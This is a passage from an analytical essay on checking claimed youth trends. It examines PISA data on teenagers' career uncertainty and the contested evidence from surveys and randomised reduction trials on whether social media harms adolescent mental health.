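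Estimates of how many young people are undecided also depend heavily on what researchers ask. In *Career decision‐making difficulties among career‐decided college students* (2024), a study of 583 students, only 7.5% were undecided. But 47.2% of those who had decided were uncomfortable with their choice, and they reported much the same difficulties as the undecided. Together the two groups make up about 51% of the sample (7.5% + 0.472 × 92.5%), so a writer could truthfully describe these students as nearly all decided, or as mostly undecided or uncomfortable with their choice. Neither the 7.5% nor the 51% is comparable with PISA's 39%, because college students are older and have already chosen to continue their education, and these students described themselves as decided or undecided.

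### When the rise began

The rise in teenagers' career uncertainty came before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT cannot have caused it. OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022. Most countries had finished the 2022 PISA survey by then, many of them months earlier. Where testing ran late, students had at most a few weeks to hear about ChatGPT and reconsider their futures. The rise had also started before 2018, and in many countries uncertainty doubled between 2015 and 2022.

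People worried about automation long before ChatGPT, so the dates don't rule out that this worry affected teenagers. But a defender of the claim who argues this would need evidence, for example that students who expected machines to take over jobs were less likely to name a job they planned to do.

The OECD says that the reasons for the increase are "unclear" and suggests several that have nothing to do with AI. The pandemic fits the dates best, because the biggest jump came between the 2018 and 2022 surveys. It disrupted the economy and probably stopped many workplace visits and careers events. In a group of 20 countries in 2018, 32% of students who had never talked to anyone about a job they wanted were uncertain, compared with 19% of those who had. Students who already have a job in mind also have more to talk about, so the conversations may not explain the gap. The pandemic cannot explain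 the growth before 2018.

More students also plan to go to university or other tertiary education. Their share rose from 61% in 2015 to 69% in 2022, and a student with years of study ahead can put off choosing a job. The extra 8% of students are too few to explain the whole rise in students without a career plan, even if all of them would otherwise have named a job. Students who were already heading for university may also have become more willing to wait. But this explanation doesn't fit well with the higher uncertainty among weak students, who are less likely to plan on university.

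Students who often cannot afford food, or who worry about having too little money after leaving school, are also more likely to be uncertain about their careers. But this compares students in a single year. Money worries could explain a rise in uncertainty only if they had become more common too, and the OECD gives no figures on that.

The 2025 survey is a better place to look for an effect of AI, because by then 46% of students in OECD countries were using chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. PISA again asked students what job they expected to have, and the OECD's *Multidimensional student learning in PISA 2025* reports that 55% of the top performers in science expect to work in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at 30. Schleicher adds that 37% of students expect to work in a higher occupational group than their parents and 31% in a lower one.

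None of these figures is a rate of career uncertainty. The tables on students' attitudes and school life don't include one either, but the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* is only one of three volumes, so a rate may still appear. A rate above 39% would fit an effect of AI, but also whatever was pushing uncertainty up before 2022. A clear acceleration after 2022 would be better evidence of an effect, especially if it was greatest where students took up chatbots fastest. A fall would count against the claim that AI is making teenagers less certain about their careers.

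### Whether a plan at 15 helps

Even if the rise is real, it may not be bad news. The OECD's main reason for concern is a set of 19 analyses that followed about 70,000 young people in eight countries into later adolescence or adulthood. The researchers adjusted for influences such as school results, family background and gender, and in 15 of the analyses, teenagers with clear plans later did better than those without on measures such as earnings, satisfaction, and being in work or education. In Canada, for example, students who were certain of their plans at 15 were 6 percentage points less likely to be out of both work and education at 25, and earned 6% more at 30.

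Three of the other analyses found no significant link. In the fourth, from Korea, students who had been certain at 15 or 16 earned 4% less a month in their mid-twenties.

The count of 15 makes the evidence look more uniform than it is. Five of the 15 analyses use the same group of British people, born in 1970, so they are not five independent confirmations. An analysis could also count as favourable even if most of its results were not. One of the British five found no link with earnings or employment, only a gain of 0.12 points on a life-satisfaction scale from 0 to 10. In Denmark and Switzerland, uncertain students later earned less only if they had done well at school. Two of the British analyses found nearly the opposite, with the smallest loss of earnings among the highest achievers. There may also be unmeasured confounders. For instance, well-connected parents could give a child both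 an early plan and a good first job.

These teenagers answered the question about their plans between 1986 and 2010. In countries where few students were uncertain then, those few may have been an unusual group with other problems. Now that 39% count as uncertain, many of them are presumably ordinary students, and the old penalty may not apply to them.

Some researchers think that uncertainty at 15 can be useful exploration. Students who keep their options open can learn more before committing and take opportunities they did not foresee. The OECD calls this "good uncertainty" and cites an English study of disadvantaged pupils aged 13 and 14. Those who were motivated and confident, and who had ambitious parents and useful careers advice, tended to do better at school and to still be in education at 18. The OECD still thinks uncertainty is more often a problem, because most of the 19 analyses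 support that view. PISA data cannot settle the matter, because students who are exploring and students who are drifting may both leave the answer blank.

Naming a job also doesn't mean that a student has a workable plan. Schleicher reports that one student in five expects a professional career but plans to leave education after secondary school. The OECD also acknowledges that most young people don't end up in the exact job they named at 15.

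### Checks for any trend

Similar problems can affect any trend that people cite as a sign of the future, whether it concerns careers, loneliness or phone use.

People should have answered the same question in the same way each time. PISA has kept the same wording since 2000, but most countries moved from paper to computers in 2015. That kind of change can affect how many people skip a question, and so can moving the question to the end of a long questionnaire. The rise between 2015 and 2022 came after the switch, so the switch did not cause it.

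The answers from both years also have to be coded the same way. Someone who compared the 25% for 2018, which includes blank answers, with the 20% from the OECD's other count for 2022 would conclude that career uncertainty had fallen.

Changes in who took part can also distort the trend. The OECD's comparison going back to 2000 avoids changes in membership by covering only the 13 member countries that took part in every relevant survey, but this leaves out most OECD countries. Several countries, including the United Kingdom, missed at least one of PISA's sampling standards in 2022. The UK had one of the largest rises, so its figure needs extra caution.

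Checking a trend also requires enough earlier readings to show how much the figure normally moves. With only two surveys, any difference looks like a trend. PISA has six readings of career uncertainty up to 2022, which is better than most. But it did not ask the question in 2009 or 2012, so it cannot show what happened between 2006 and 2015.

The last check is whether the trend began before or after its supposed cause. The trend toward career uncertainty, like those toward lower birth rates and long hours on the phone, began before ChatGPT existed. ChatGPT may still have accelerated it, but only figures from 2025 onward can show whether it did.

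## Checking the cause: what surveys show about screens and well-being

A writer can be right about a trend but wrong about its cause. Causes can be hard to check, and researchers have argued for almost ten years about whether phones and social media worsened teenagers' mental health. If they did, the trend gives some reason to fear technology that holds teenagers' attention even better, but otherwise it is poor evidence about AI.

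The American psychologist Jean Twenge made the case against phones in a book and an article in 2017. Scientific American summarises her claim as saying that smartphones had destroyed a generation of teenagers. Her evidence came from two large American surveys, Monitoring the Future and the Youth Risk Behavior Survey. *Considering All of the Data on Digital-Media Use and Depressive Symptoms* (2020), a reply to some of her critics, restates her case. Depressive symptoms and suicide have risen since 2012, and in both surveys teenagers who use digital media more also report more depressive symptoms.

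Most of the dispute has been about the link between screen use and well-being among teenagers who answered the same survey, rather than about the rise over time.

### Running every defensible analysis

Measuring the link between screens and well-being requires many choices. Well-being could mean happiness, self-esteem, a set of questions about depression, or an average of several of these. Technology use could mean social media alone or everything with a screen. Different choices can give quite different answers, and a researcher who tries several and reports one may not notice how much the result depends on that choice. Statistical significance is little help because, in samples this large, even tiny associations can be significant.

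In 2019 Amy Orben, who later wrote the history of technology panics, and Andrew Przybylski reanalysed Twenge's two surveys and a British one using specification curves, which show how a result varies across many reasonable analyses of the same data. Uri Simonsohn and colleagues, who devised the method, had tried it on a paper claiming that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Only a few of the 1,728 reasonable analyses they found gave a significant result.

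Orben describes the procedure in full in a chapter of her thesis, *Improving Transparency*. The procedure starts with a list of the defensible choices. The Youth Risk Behavior Survey is the simplest case. A researcher can use its five questions on sadness and suicide singly or average them in any combination, which gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 measures of well-being. The survey has one question about television and one about other devices, which can be used separately or averaged, giving three measures of technology use. The researcher can also include or omit control variables and score the five well-being questions in two ways. That makes 31 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 372 analyses.

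The British survey, the Millennium Cohort Study, asks so many questions that the same counting gives 603,979,752 possible analyses. Orben and Przybylski ran 20,004 of them: those using measures from earlier research, and a random selection of the rest.

For each combination, they fitted a straight line and recorded its standardised coefficient, which is how many SDs higher or lower well-being is when technology use is one SD higher. (Without control variables, this is the correlation.) They then plotted all the results from most negative to most positive. A panel below the curve marks the choices behind each point, so readers can see which ones raise or lower the result.

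Finally, the researchers tested whether chance could produce such a curve. They removed the link from the data, drew 500 random samples from the result, and repeated the whole analysis on each. None of the 500 samples had a median link as large as the one in the real data.

| Survey | Teenagers | Analyses | Median coefficient | Median variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youth Risk Behavior Survey (US) | 74,814 | 372 | −0.035 | 0.1% |
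| Monitoring the Future (US) | 268,672 | 40,966 | −0.005 | under 0.1% |
| Millennium Cohort Study (UK) | 11,872 | 20,004 | −0.032 | 0.4% |

The three samples total 355,358 people. The well-known finding that technology use explains "at most 0.4%" of the variation in well-being is the median across analyses of the British sample, so some analyses gave higher figures. When social media was the only measure of technology use, the British median was 0.9%.

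The British row also looks wrong, because its median variance explained is higher than the 0.1% you get by squaring the median coefficient, −0.032. The mismatch arises because some British analyses found that heavier users were happier. Positive and negative coefficients partly cancel out in the median coefficient, but both count as variance explained.

Orben and Przybylski also found where Twenge's 2017 analysis fell on the curve for Monitoring the Future. For social media, it was at the 12th percentile, so nearly nine in ten of the other ways to analyze the data gave a less negative result, though some gave a more negative one. For reading news online, it was near the middle.

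### How small is 0.4%?

An effect that explains 0.4% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, the square root of 0.004. If we split teenagers into heavier and lighter users, with half in each group, the gap between the groups' averages is about twice the correlation, or 0.13 standard deviations. A randomly chosen lighter user would be happier than a randomly chosen heavier user about 54% of the time. In the Oxford Internet Institute's press release for the study, *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing*, one of the researchers concludes that a teenager's hours on devices are almost useless for predicting how she feels.

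The same data can sound far more alarming. *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, a commentary by Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020) on another paper by Orben and Przybylski, cites an Irish survey in which 12.0% of heavy screen users had problems of adjustment, nearly double the 6.4% of light users. But if one child in ten is a heavy user and everyone else has the light users' rate, the correlation between heavy use and having problems is about 0.07, which again explains about 0.4% of the variance.

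So "nearly twice the risk" and "0.4% of the variation" can describe the same children. Most heavy users have no such problem, and most children with a problem are not heavy users, so the correlation is low. A parent of a heavy user may still care about the extra five or six cases in every hundred. *Two common practices that minimize evidence of risks* argues that, across the literature, researchers who report only correlations hide a risk concentrated in heavy users.

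Neither way of putting it bears on cause, since unhappy children may spend longer on screens.

### Potatoes, glasses and heroin

To give a sense of scale, Orben and Przybylski ran the same analysis on other parts of teenagers' lives. In the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, the link between eating potatoes and low well-being was 0.86 times as strong as the link for technology use. In the British data, the link for wearing glasses was about 1.5 times as strong as the one for technology use. The potato comparison was popular with newspapers and with people who thought the worry about phones was silly.

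Large surveys find many faint links between things that have little to do with each other, and the comparison does show that the link between technology and well-being is about that faint. A correlation of this size is not enough on its own to infer harm.

It cannot show that technology is harmless, though. In the same British data, the link with low well-being was 1.02 times as strong for binge drinking as for technology use, and 0.96 times as strong for being arrested. If the comparison with potatoes meant that phones do not matter, the same reasoning would mean that binge drinking does not matter for 14-year-olds.

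*Underestimating digital media harm* (Twenge, Haidt and colleagues, 2020) responded with another comparison, saying that for girls, social media use was "far more important than exercise, or even than heroin use" (quoted on the Digital Wellbeing blog in *Question*). This comparison has the opposite flaw. Very few girls take heroin, and a rare exposure cannot explain much variation, however harmful it is. If one girl in 500 used heroin and scored a full standard deviation lower on well-being as a result, heroin would explain about 0.2% of the variation in well-being between girls. That is half the figure for technology, even though heroin is far more dangerous than a phone to a girl who uses it.

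### What the critics objected to

The heroin line got the attention, but the critics had better arguments. Twenge, Blake and colleagues listed six decisions that they thought had made the link between screens and well-being look weaker. Although they were discussing a companion paper based on time diaries, several of their points also apply to the 0.4% figure.

Orben and Przybylski averaged social media with television and other screens, which dilutes the result because television has a weaker link with well-being. *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012* adds that teenagers have watched less television since 2010, so television cannot explain a rise in depression. Orben and Przybylski also analysed boys and girls together, though the decline in mental health was much steeper among girls. They fitted straight lines to the data, though several studies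 find that people who use screens for about an hour a day are slightly better off than non-users. A straight line through a curve like that understates how badly the heaviest users are doing.

The most consequential objection concerns Orben and Przybylski's control variables, which included how close teenagers were to their parents. If troubled families produce both unhappy children and heavy phone use, closeness is a confounder and the adjustment is right. But if heavy phone use makes children unhappy by pulling them away from their parents, closeness is a mediator, meaning a step in how the harm happens, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect from the estimate. The critics also noticed that the control for attitudes to school included being unhappy at school, which is close to adjusting for unhappiness itself.

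In the British data, the median coefficient was −0.068 without controls and −0.005 with them. (The two figures come from partly different teenagers, since many had not answered all the extra questions.) Nearly the whole link depends on whether the controls belong in the analysis. Some, such as family income and long-term illness, are hard to object to. A survey taken at one moment cannot settle whether closeness to parents belongs, because it does not show whether closeness or screen use changed first.

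Orben and Przybylski replied in the same journal. They plotted technology use alongside time spent listening to music, whose link with low well-being was more than 30 times as strong in the Monitoring the Future survey. Few people think music makes teenagers miserable, and it seems likelier that miserable teenagers listen to more of it. They also cited a statistical warning about splitting a continuous measure into groups. Comparing "heavy" with "light" users does restore some of the analyst's freedom that specification curves are meant to expose, because the analyst can choose whether heavy use starts at three hours or five.

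In 2022, researchers reran the specification curves on all three surveys and reproduced the original results using the original settings. They then looked at each activity separately, split boys from girls, dropped possible mediators from the controls, and stopped questionnaires with many subscales from dominating the count. With these changes, the median link between social media and poor mental health for girls was between 0.11 and 0.24, or roughly 1% to 6% of the variation.

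This settled some of the dispute. The original arithmetic was sound, but the 0.4% figure was never a good estimate for girls and social media. Other points still depend on judgement. A critic can say that the new analysis picked out the subgroup where the link was strongest. A defender can answer that people had been worried about girls and social media from the start. That seems to me the right way to define the question, but it doesn't settle which controls to drop.

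### Measuring screen time

All these figures depend on teenagers' own estimates of their screen time, and people are bad at estimating it. Researchers can instead ask them to fill in a diary of a whole day. In their companion paper, Orben and Przybylski found that diaries and survey answers agreed poorly, with a correlation of 0.18 in the Irish data. Twenge, Blake and colleagues replied that the two methods had asked about different activities. For gaming, which both covered, the correlation was 0.33. That is respectable, since the diary covered one weekday and the survey asked about a typical one, but it still leaves a lot of error.

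Random error in teenagers' reports of their screen use makes the observed correlation with well-being weaker than the true one. If their reports correlate 0.5 with their actual use, an observed correlation of 0.06 corresponds to a true one of about 0.13, and the variance explained rises from 0.4% to 1.6%.

Other errors can create a link where none exists. A teenager in a low mood may rate her life badly and also overestimate how much time she spends on her phone. In the British data, the median coefficient was −0.046 when teenagers rated their own well-being and almost exactly zero when their parents or carers did. Orben suspects that part of the link arises because the same person answers the questions about screens and well-being. But the gap could also arise because parents don't know how their children feel.

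### Which came first

Surveys that follow the same teenagers for months or years can at least show the order of events. Researchers usually test whether social media use in one year predicts depression in the next, after allowing for depression in the first year, and then test the reverse.

Odgers (2024), a developmental psychologist, reviewed Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* in *Nature*. She wrote that where such studies find a link, it suggests that young people with existing problems use social media more, or differently. Haidt, a social psychologist, argues that heavy use makes teenagers, especially girls, depressed. Alec McClean and Jake Lebwohl defended his view in *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression* (2025), published in After Babel, the newsletter Haidt writes with Zach Rausch. They examined three studies that Odgers had cited and three that she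 had not.

Odgers's evidence is weaker than her summary suggests. A study of 2,891 Finnish teenagers found that depression predicted later social media use and not the reverse, but it measured how often they chatted and posted, not how long they spent on social media. A meta-analysis that included 24 longitudinal studies found no link in either direction between social media use and psychological distress, which supports neither Odgers's claim about direction nor Haidt's. In a study of 597 Canadian pupils, depression predicted later social media use among girls, with a coefficient of 0.13. Among boys, use predicted later depression with a coefficient of 0.15, which just missed statistical significance. With so few pupils, that result is weak evidence that no effect exists.

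On the other side, a study of 6,595 American teenagers found that those who used social media for more than three hours a day were 60% more likely than non-users to have problems such as anxiety and depression later on. The researchers adjusted for mental health as it was a year before they measured social media use. That doesn't account for teenagers whose mood collapsed during that year and who then took to their phones, so low mood could still explain some of the link.

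The best of the six is probably a 2025 study by Jason Nagata and colleagues, which used a survey that has followed more than 10,000 American children since they were 9 or 10. The study compared each child with their own average, which removes constant confounders, such as lasting differences in temperament or family background. When children used social media more than was usual for them, they had slightly more depressive symptoms a year later, with coefficients of 0.07 and 0.09 in successive years. More depressive symptoms did not predict more use. A confounder that changes from year to year, such as a new school or the start of bullying, could still produce this pattern.

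McClean and Lebwohl overstate their case when they conclude that all three of their preferred studies found that social media use predicts later depression. By their own account, the third study tested only whether earlier problems predict later use, and it found that anxiety and depression did not. That study also used the same survey as Nagata's, so the two are not independent.

Teague, Somoray and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence so far in *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development*, a meta-analysis of 153 longitudinal studies. Social media use correlated with later depression at 0.09, which accounts for about 0.8% of the variance. The correlation remained when they included only the good-quality studies. But only about a fifth of the results they collected adjusted for how the children were doing at the start, so many of the children counted as depressed later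 may already have been depressed then.

The link was also strongest in studies lasting a year or less, at 0.12, and fell to 0.03 in studies longer than three years. If social media did slow, cumulative damage, one might expect the link to be stronger in longer studies. The pattern better fits a short-lived effect, or a bad patch that temporarily raises both phone use and depression. However, this comparison is based on few studies.

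Experts read the result differently. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis*, Orben said the result strengthens the claim that social media may cause harm but does not prove it. The psychologist Chris Ferguson said screen time predicts "barely 1% or less" of mental health outcomes, and that even this is probably too high. He also pointed to publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results. However, the usual test found this bias only for substance use and for video games and aggression, not for depression.

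Another study from 2026, *Longitudinal Effects of Adolescent Digital Media Use on Mental Health*, followed a nationally representative sample into young adulthood. It found modest links between patterns of digital media use and both suicide attempts and short-term memory.

Odgers' claim that depression mainly leads to social media use, rather than the reverse, now looks weak. The newer evidence suggests that social media use has some effect on depression, as Haidt proposes, but the effect is small, and nobody has ruled out a third factor that changes over time.

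### The argument about blending

The dispute over mixed groups returned in 2025. Three multi-country studies by Przybylski and Matti Vuorre had found little sign that the spread of Facebook and the internet was associated with lower well-being. In *How Three Studies by Vuorre and Przybylski May Have Obscured the Impact*, Sigaud, Rausch, McClean and Haidt argued that averaging over ages, countries and technologies could hide harm to teenage girls. In one study, Facebook had supplied the data, chosen the 72 countries and set the youngest age group at 13 to 34, so most of the "young" users were adults. They added that one survey had only about 40 respondents for each combination of country, year, sex and age group.

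In *Where Science Meets Discourse*, Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) replied that they had estimated results separately for each country, reported the limits of Facebook's data themselves, and never set out to study teenage girls' use of social media. They had also said repeatedly that their results were not evidence for or against a causal effect.

Despite the tone of their exchange, both sides accept that the three studies cannot show that social media is safe for teenage girls. The critics later gave their commentary a blunter title, *Why Three Studies by Vuorre and Przybylski Should Not Be Used*, and the reply gives little reason to cite the studies as evidence about teenage girls. The people most at fault are those who cite an average over whole populations as though it were a finding about 14-year-old girls.

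### What a judge may conclude

A third factor can easily explain a weak correlation. In the British data, being bullied had a link of −0.21 with well-being. If bullying also had a correlation of 0.3 with technology use, it would produce a link of 0.21 × 0.3, or about 0.06, between technology use and low well-being. Squaring that gives the full 0.4% of variation, even if technology did no harm. Sewall and Parry (2024), in *Social media and youth mental health*, use simulations to show how leaving out such confounders can bias researchers' conclusions.

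The link of up to 0.24 for girls and social media is harder to dismiss. On the same figures, bullying could not fully explain it even if it correlated perfectly with social media use, because 0.21 × 1 is less than 0.24. Several confounders together might explain it, or depression might lead girls to spend more time online. But someone who thinks the link is spurious ought to name the other causes and show that they are strong enough to produce it.

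A judge can therefore reject the claim that screen time is the main reason some teenagers are unhappier than others, and still accept that girls who use social media heavily are more often depressed, by a margin that would matter if social media were the cause. Surveys of individuals do not show how much of the decline since 2012 is due to phones. For example, if social media had lowered every teenager's well-being equally, whether or not they used it, the correlation between use and well-being would be zero.

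The amount of evidence needed depends on the decision. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) found that professional scientific bodies made different recommendations after reading similar research on social media. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) ask whether social media is reasonably safe for children. On that question, a parent or regulator may sensibly act on a modest but credible risk. A forecaster who wants to predict similar harm from advanced AI needs to know more, starting with how much better the same teenagers would feel if they used social media less.

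## Checking the cause: what happens when people cut their use

Surveys cannot show how the same teenagers would have felt with less social media. Randomised trials come closer because researchers choose at random who cuts down, so the confounders that distort survey results should be roughly balanced between the groups. Researchers have now run dozens of these trials, and much of the argument is about how to combine their results.

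### Ferguson's 27 experiments

In early 2024 Chris Ferguson, the psychologist who doubts that screen time predicts much, published a meta-analysis of 27 experiments. In 20 of them, people gave up social media or used it less, for between one day and ten weeks. Most of the other seven were laboratory studies in which people spent a few minutes on a site such as Facebook. Ferguson gave each experiment a single effect size, positive if people were better off with less social media, and the average was 0.088 standard deviations.

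In Ferguson's meta-analysis of social media reduction experiments, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect, meaning the range of averages that fit the data reasonably well, ran from −0.018 to 0.197. After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* (2024), a three-part critique by Haidt, Rausch and the independent scholar David Stein, quotes Ferguson's conclusion that average effects are "no different from zero". Ferguson thought this undermined the claim that teenagers would feel better if they used social media less. In a tweet he later deleted, he wrote that cutting down had "NO impact on mental health".

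That goes too far. The data fit an effect of 0.17 about as well as they fit an effect of zero. Ferguson could fairly have made the weaker claim that any effect was too small to matter by the standard he had set in advance, since the whole interval lies below his threshold of 0.21.

The effects also vary widely around the average. Jané (2024), in *A Statistical Interrogation of “The Case for Causality, Part 1”*, reproduced Ferguson's average and estimated that 95% of such experiments have true effects between −0.41 and 0.59. If so, giving up social media helps substantially in some settings and hurts in others, and a single average is not very informative until someone explains why the effects differ.

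### Long trials and short ones

Haidt and Rausch thought the explanation was the length of the trials. Heavy users who stop may feel worse for several days, as smokers do, so a one-day trial would measure withdrawal and miss any later benefit. Using Ferguson's effect sizes, they found an average of 0.20 in the ten trials that lasted at least two weeks and −0.17 in the four that lasted less than a week.

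Jané, a graduate student who works on meta-analysis, objected to how they had done this. They had chosen the groups after the results were known, given no confidence intervals, and taken simple averages, so a trial with 88 people counted as much as one with 1,661. When he weighted the ten longer trials properly, the average was 0.177, with an interval from −0.005 to 0.360. He then fitted a straight line to the results by length in weeks, instead of sorting the trials into groups, and found no trend.

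Haidt and Rausch accepted part of this and added weighted figures to their article. Their new average for the longer trials was 0.16, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.26. Jané's interval is wider mainly because he estimated the spread of true effects from all 27 experiments, which vary more than the ten longer trials alone.

In *A Response to Jonathan Haidt's Response* (2024), Jané moved the cut-off for trial length to show how much it mattered. The average effect fell to 0.098 for trials of more than two weeks and to 0.045 for trials of more than three. However, the last figure comes from only two trials, and Jané appears to have entered some lengths wrongly. He recorded two trials led by Melissa Hunt, both with larger effects than average, as lasting one week, while After Babel lists them at three and four weeks. Adding the four-week trial would raise the 0.045 to about 0.09. The same entries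 went into his straight line, so its flatness is weaker evidence than it looks.

Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, reanalysed the data in the same journal as Ferguson's paper. They dropped the seven experiments that had not asked anyone to cut down and split the rest by length, at one week. People asked to cut down ended up 0.175 SD worse off in the shorter trials and 0.156 SD better off in the longer ones. A curve fitted the data better than a straight line, with the benefit greatest at around three weeks. Jané had also fitted a curve and found a rise followed by a slow fall, but he thought the result too uncertain to say much. Only one of the 20 trials lasted more than four weeks, so nobody knows whether the benefit fades.

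The evidence for withdrawal is thin too. It comes from four trials, and in one, researchers took high-school pupils' phones away for a school day, which is not quite the same as giving up social media. Without that trial, the simple average for the short group shrinks from −0.17 to −0.11. People might also feel worse in the first days simply because they miss their friends and have less to do.

Reasoning about these results risks becoming circular, because someone could conclude that social media was harming people if they feel better after quitting, and that they were addicted to it if they feel worse. To test the withdrawal theory fairly, researchers would measure the same people's mood every few days and see whether it dips and then rises above where it started.

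### Disputed entries

Rausch and Haidt also went through Ferguson's individual figures. The oddest comes from an experiment in which 40 people spent half an hour walking on a treadmill, studying, using social media, or sitting in a quiet room. Their mood fell while they used social media, but it fell further while they sat doing nothing. Ferguson compared those two conditions and recorded an effect of −0.365, the strongest evidence in his collection that social media is good for people. Andrew Lepp, one of the experimenters, disputed that reading, but Ferguson replied that he was comfortable with it.

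Ferguson also recorded an effect of exactly zero for a two-week trial whose experimenters had reported less depression and more life satisfaction. He said he was interested in the results up to six months later, by which time the groups had largely converged. Some of his sample sizes were also wrong. He counted 600 people in a one-day trial that only 297 had finished, and he agreed that he had listed twice the actual number of participants for the treadmill experiment.

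Stein calculated that correcting the treadmill experiment's result alone to +0.27 raises the overall average to 0.106 and moves the interval just above zero. The table shows how the estimate changed with each reanalysis.

| Analysis | What changed | Average effect (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | Original 27 experiments | 0.088 | −0.018 to 0.197 |
| Stein | One effect size corrected | 0.106 | 0.002 to 0.210 |
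| Stein | Two effect sizes and three sample sizes corrected, two studies removed | 0.146 | 0.048 to 0.244 |
| Stein | Only the 11 trials that measured depression or anxiety, with Ferguson's figures | 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.40 |
| Haidt and Rausch | Only the ten trials of two weeks or more | 0.16 | 0.06 to 0.26 |
| Jané | The same ten trials, with the spread of true effects estimated from all 27 | 0.177 | −0.005 to 0.360 |
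| Thrul and colleagues | Only trials of one week or more | 0.156 | Above zero |

Every correction Stein made raises the average. This could mean that Ferguson's mistakes all favoured his conclusion, or that his critics looked hardest at the figures they disliked. Both are probably true to some extent. The corrections to the sample sizes are hard to dispute, but whether the zero is right depends on whether one cares about the effect after two weeks or six months.

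Stein puts little weight on the figure of 0.26, though it looks like the best evidence against Ferguson. Ferguson averaged different outcomes in different studies, so one effect size might combine depression with loneliness, and another anxiety with self-esteem. He did not publish the components or provide them when Stein asked.

The two sides are closer than they sound. For people who cut down for a week or more, most of these estimates fall between 0.15 and 0.26, and much of the dispute is over whether an interval narrowly includes zero. Even Jané thinks social media probably does some harm on average, but he considers these trials poor evidence of it.

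### Newer and larger collections

Later meta-analyses don't rely on Ferguson's figures. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) combined 32 articles covering 5,544 people with an average age of 23. Restricting social media improved well-being by 0.17 standard deviations (interval 0.08 to 0.27). Burnell and colleagues call this only weak support for restriction because the effect is small.

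*Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (2025) looked only at depression, in ten trials with 1,491 people. The average benefit was 0.28 SD, or 0.25 after an adjustment for publication bias. The effect was about twice as large in trials where people were asked to limit their use as in trials where they were asked to quit, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

The largest of the three, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, appeared in June 2026 and included 35 studies and 7,160 people. It found benefits of 0.22 SD for depression, 0.19 for anxiety and 0.36 for well-being. It also estimated that a short-term worldwide cut in use could relieve about 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms. That worldwide estimate extrapolates from trials in which mostly college-aged volunteers changed their habits for one to three weeks.

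These collections differ on whether longer trials show larger effects. Burnell and colleagues found no consistent pattern, and the ten depression trials showed none, but the 2026 analysis found larger effects on depression in longer trials. The collections are also not independent tests. Some of the trials in Ferguson's collection are among the ten depression trials, and both sides of the dispute have drawn on *Social Media and Mental Health*, a running collection that Haidt, Rausch and Twenge maintain. Ferguson credited two bloggers with helping him find studies, and their list came from that collection.

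For two groups of equal size, an effect of 0.2 SD corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1, close to the 0.09 that Teague and colleagues found between social media use and later depression. The two figures measure slightly different things, because most trials only reduce use temporarily, but their similarity makes it harder to attribute the survey link entirely to confounders.

### The largest trials find the smallest effects

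In the biggest trial in Ferguson's collection, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of American adults to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with friends and family and some watching television alone. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Their well-being was 0.09 standard deviations higher than the control group's.

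With 1,661 people, the Allcott trial measured its effect far more precisely than the others, yet it had only a modest influence on the average. If each study were weighted by 1/SE², where SE is the standard error, the Allcott trial would count about 20 times as much as the trial with 88 people. But these meta-analyses assume that the true effect differs from study to study, so they use 1/(SE² + τ²), where τ² is the estimated variance of the true effects. In Ferguson's data, SE² is 0.002 for the Allcott trial and 0.047 for the 88-person trial, while τ² is 0.056. The weights are then about 17 and 10, so the Allcott trial counts less than twice as much.

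Allcott and a larger team later ran two trials before the 2020 election, with about 35,000 people in all. Giving up Facebook for six weeks, rather than just the first week, improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 SD. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.04 SD.

Publication bias could explain why large trials find smaller effects than small ones, because small trials that find little effect may never be published. The standard test found no clear sign of this bias in the ten depression trials, but it often misses bias with so few trials. The difference could also come from what participants gave up. Someone who gives up only Facebook can spend the time on TikTok, while students in many of the small trials had to limit several apps at once. A cautious estimate of the benefit to adults of giving up one platform is probably below 0.1 SD, though the benefit of a broader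 cut could be greater.

### What these trials cannot rule out

People in these experiments know whether they have cut their social media use, whereas a drug trial gives the control group a dummy pill so that both groups have the same expectations. Many volunteers presumably signed up because they suspected that social media was bad for them. A student who has to rate her own mood after three weeks without it has some reason to report that the effort was worthwhile.

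This could explain much of an effect as small as 0.2 SD, but it cannot easily explain why people in the short trials reported feeling worse. A sceptic could answer that people expect the first day without a phone to be unpleasant. Researchers could reduce the problem by using measures that depend less on opinion, such as sleep recorded by a device or visits to a doctor, but most of the trials rely on questionnaires.

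Some trials also fail to create much difference in use between the groups. In one, researchers asked one group of students to cut their use by half and a control group to cut theirs by a tenth. Phone data showed that the first group cut their use by 58% and the control group by 50%. If the two groups then feel the same, that is not evidence that social media is harmless.

In another trial, some of the 121 students had to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes a day each, while the rest got no instructions. The limited group kept to the limits but spent more time on messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and its total screen time went up. Rausch and Haidt call both experiments failures and would leave them out. Jané would keep this one, because most people don't consider messaging social media, and because many other trials never checked what people did instead. His second reason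 is a good one, since those trials may have had the same problem without detecting it, and it would be unfair to drop only the trial that measured it.

The most serious gap for a claim about teenagers is age. A 2026 review of 40 experiments found none with participants under 16. Burnell and colleagues likewise found only studies of college students and adults. A 23-year-old who quits for three weeks keeps the friends and habits she formed as a teenager, so her result is weak evidence about a 13-year-old who has yet to form them. Her result may also miss effects on a whole generation, because one person can't escape those by logging off.

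### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

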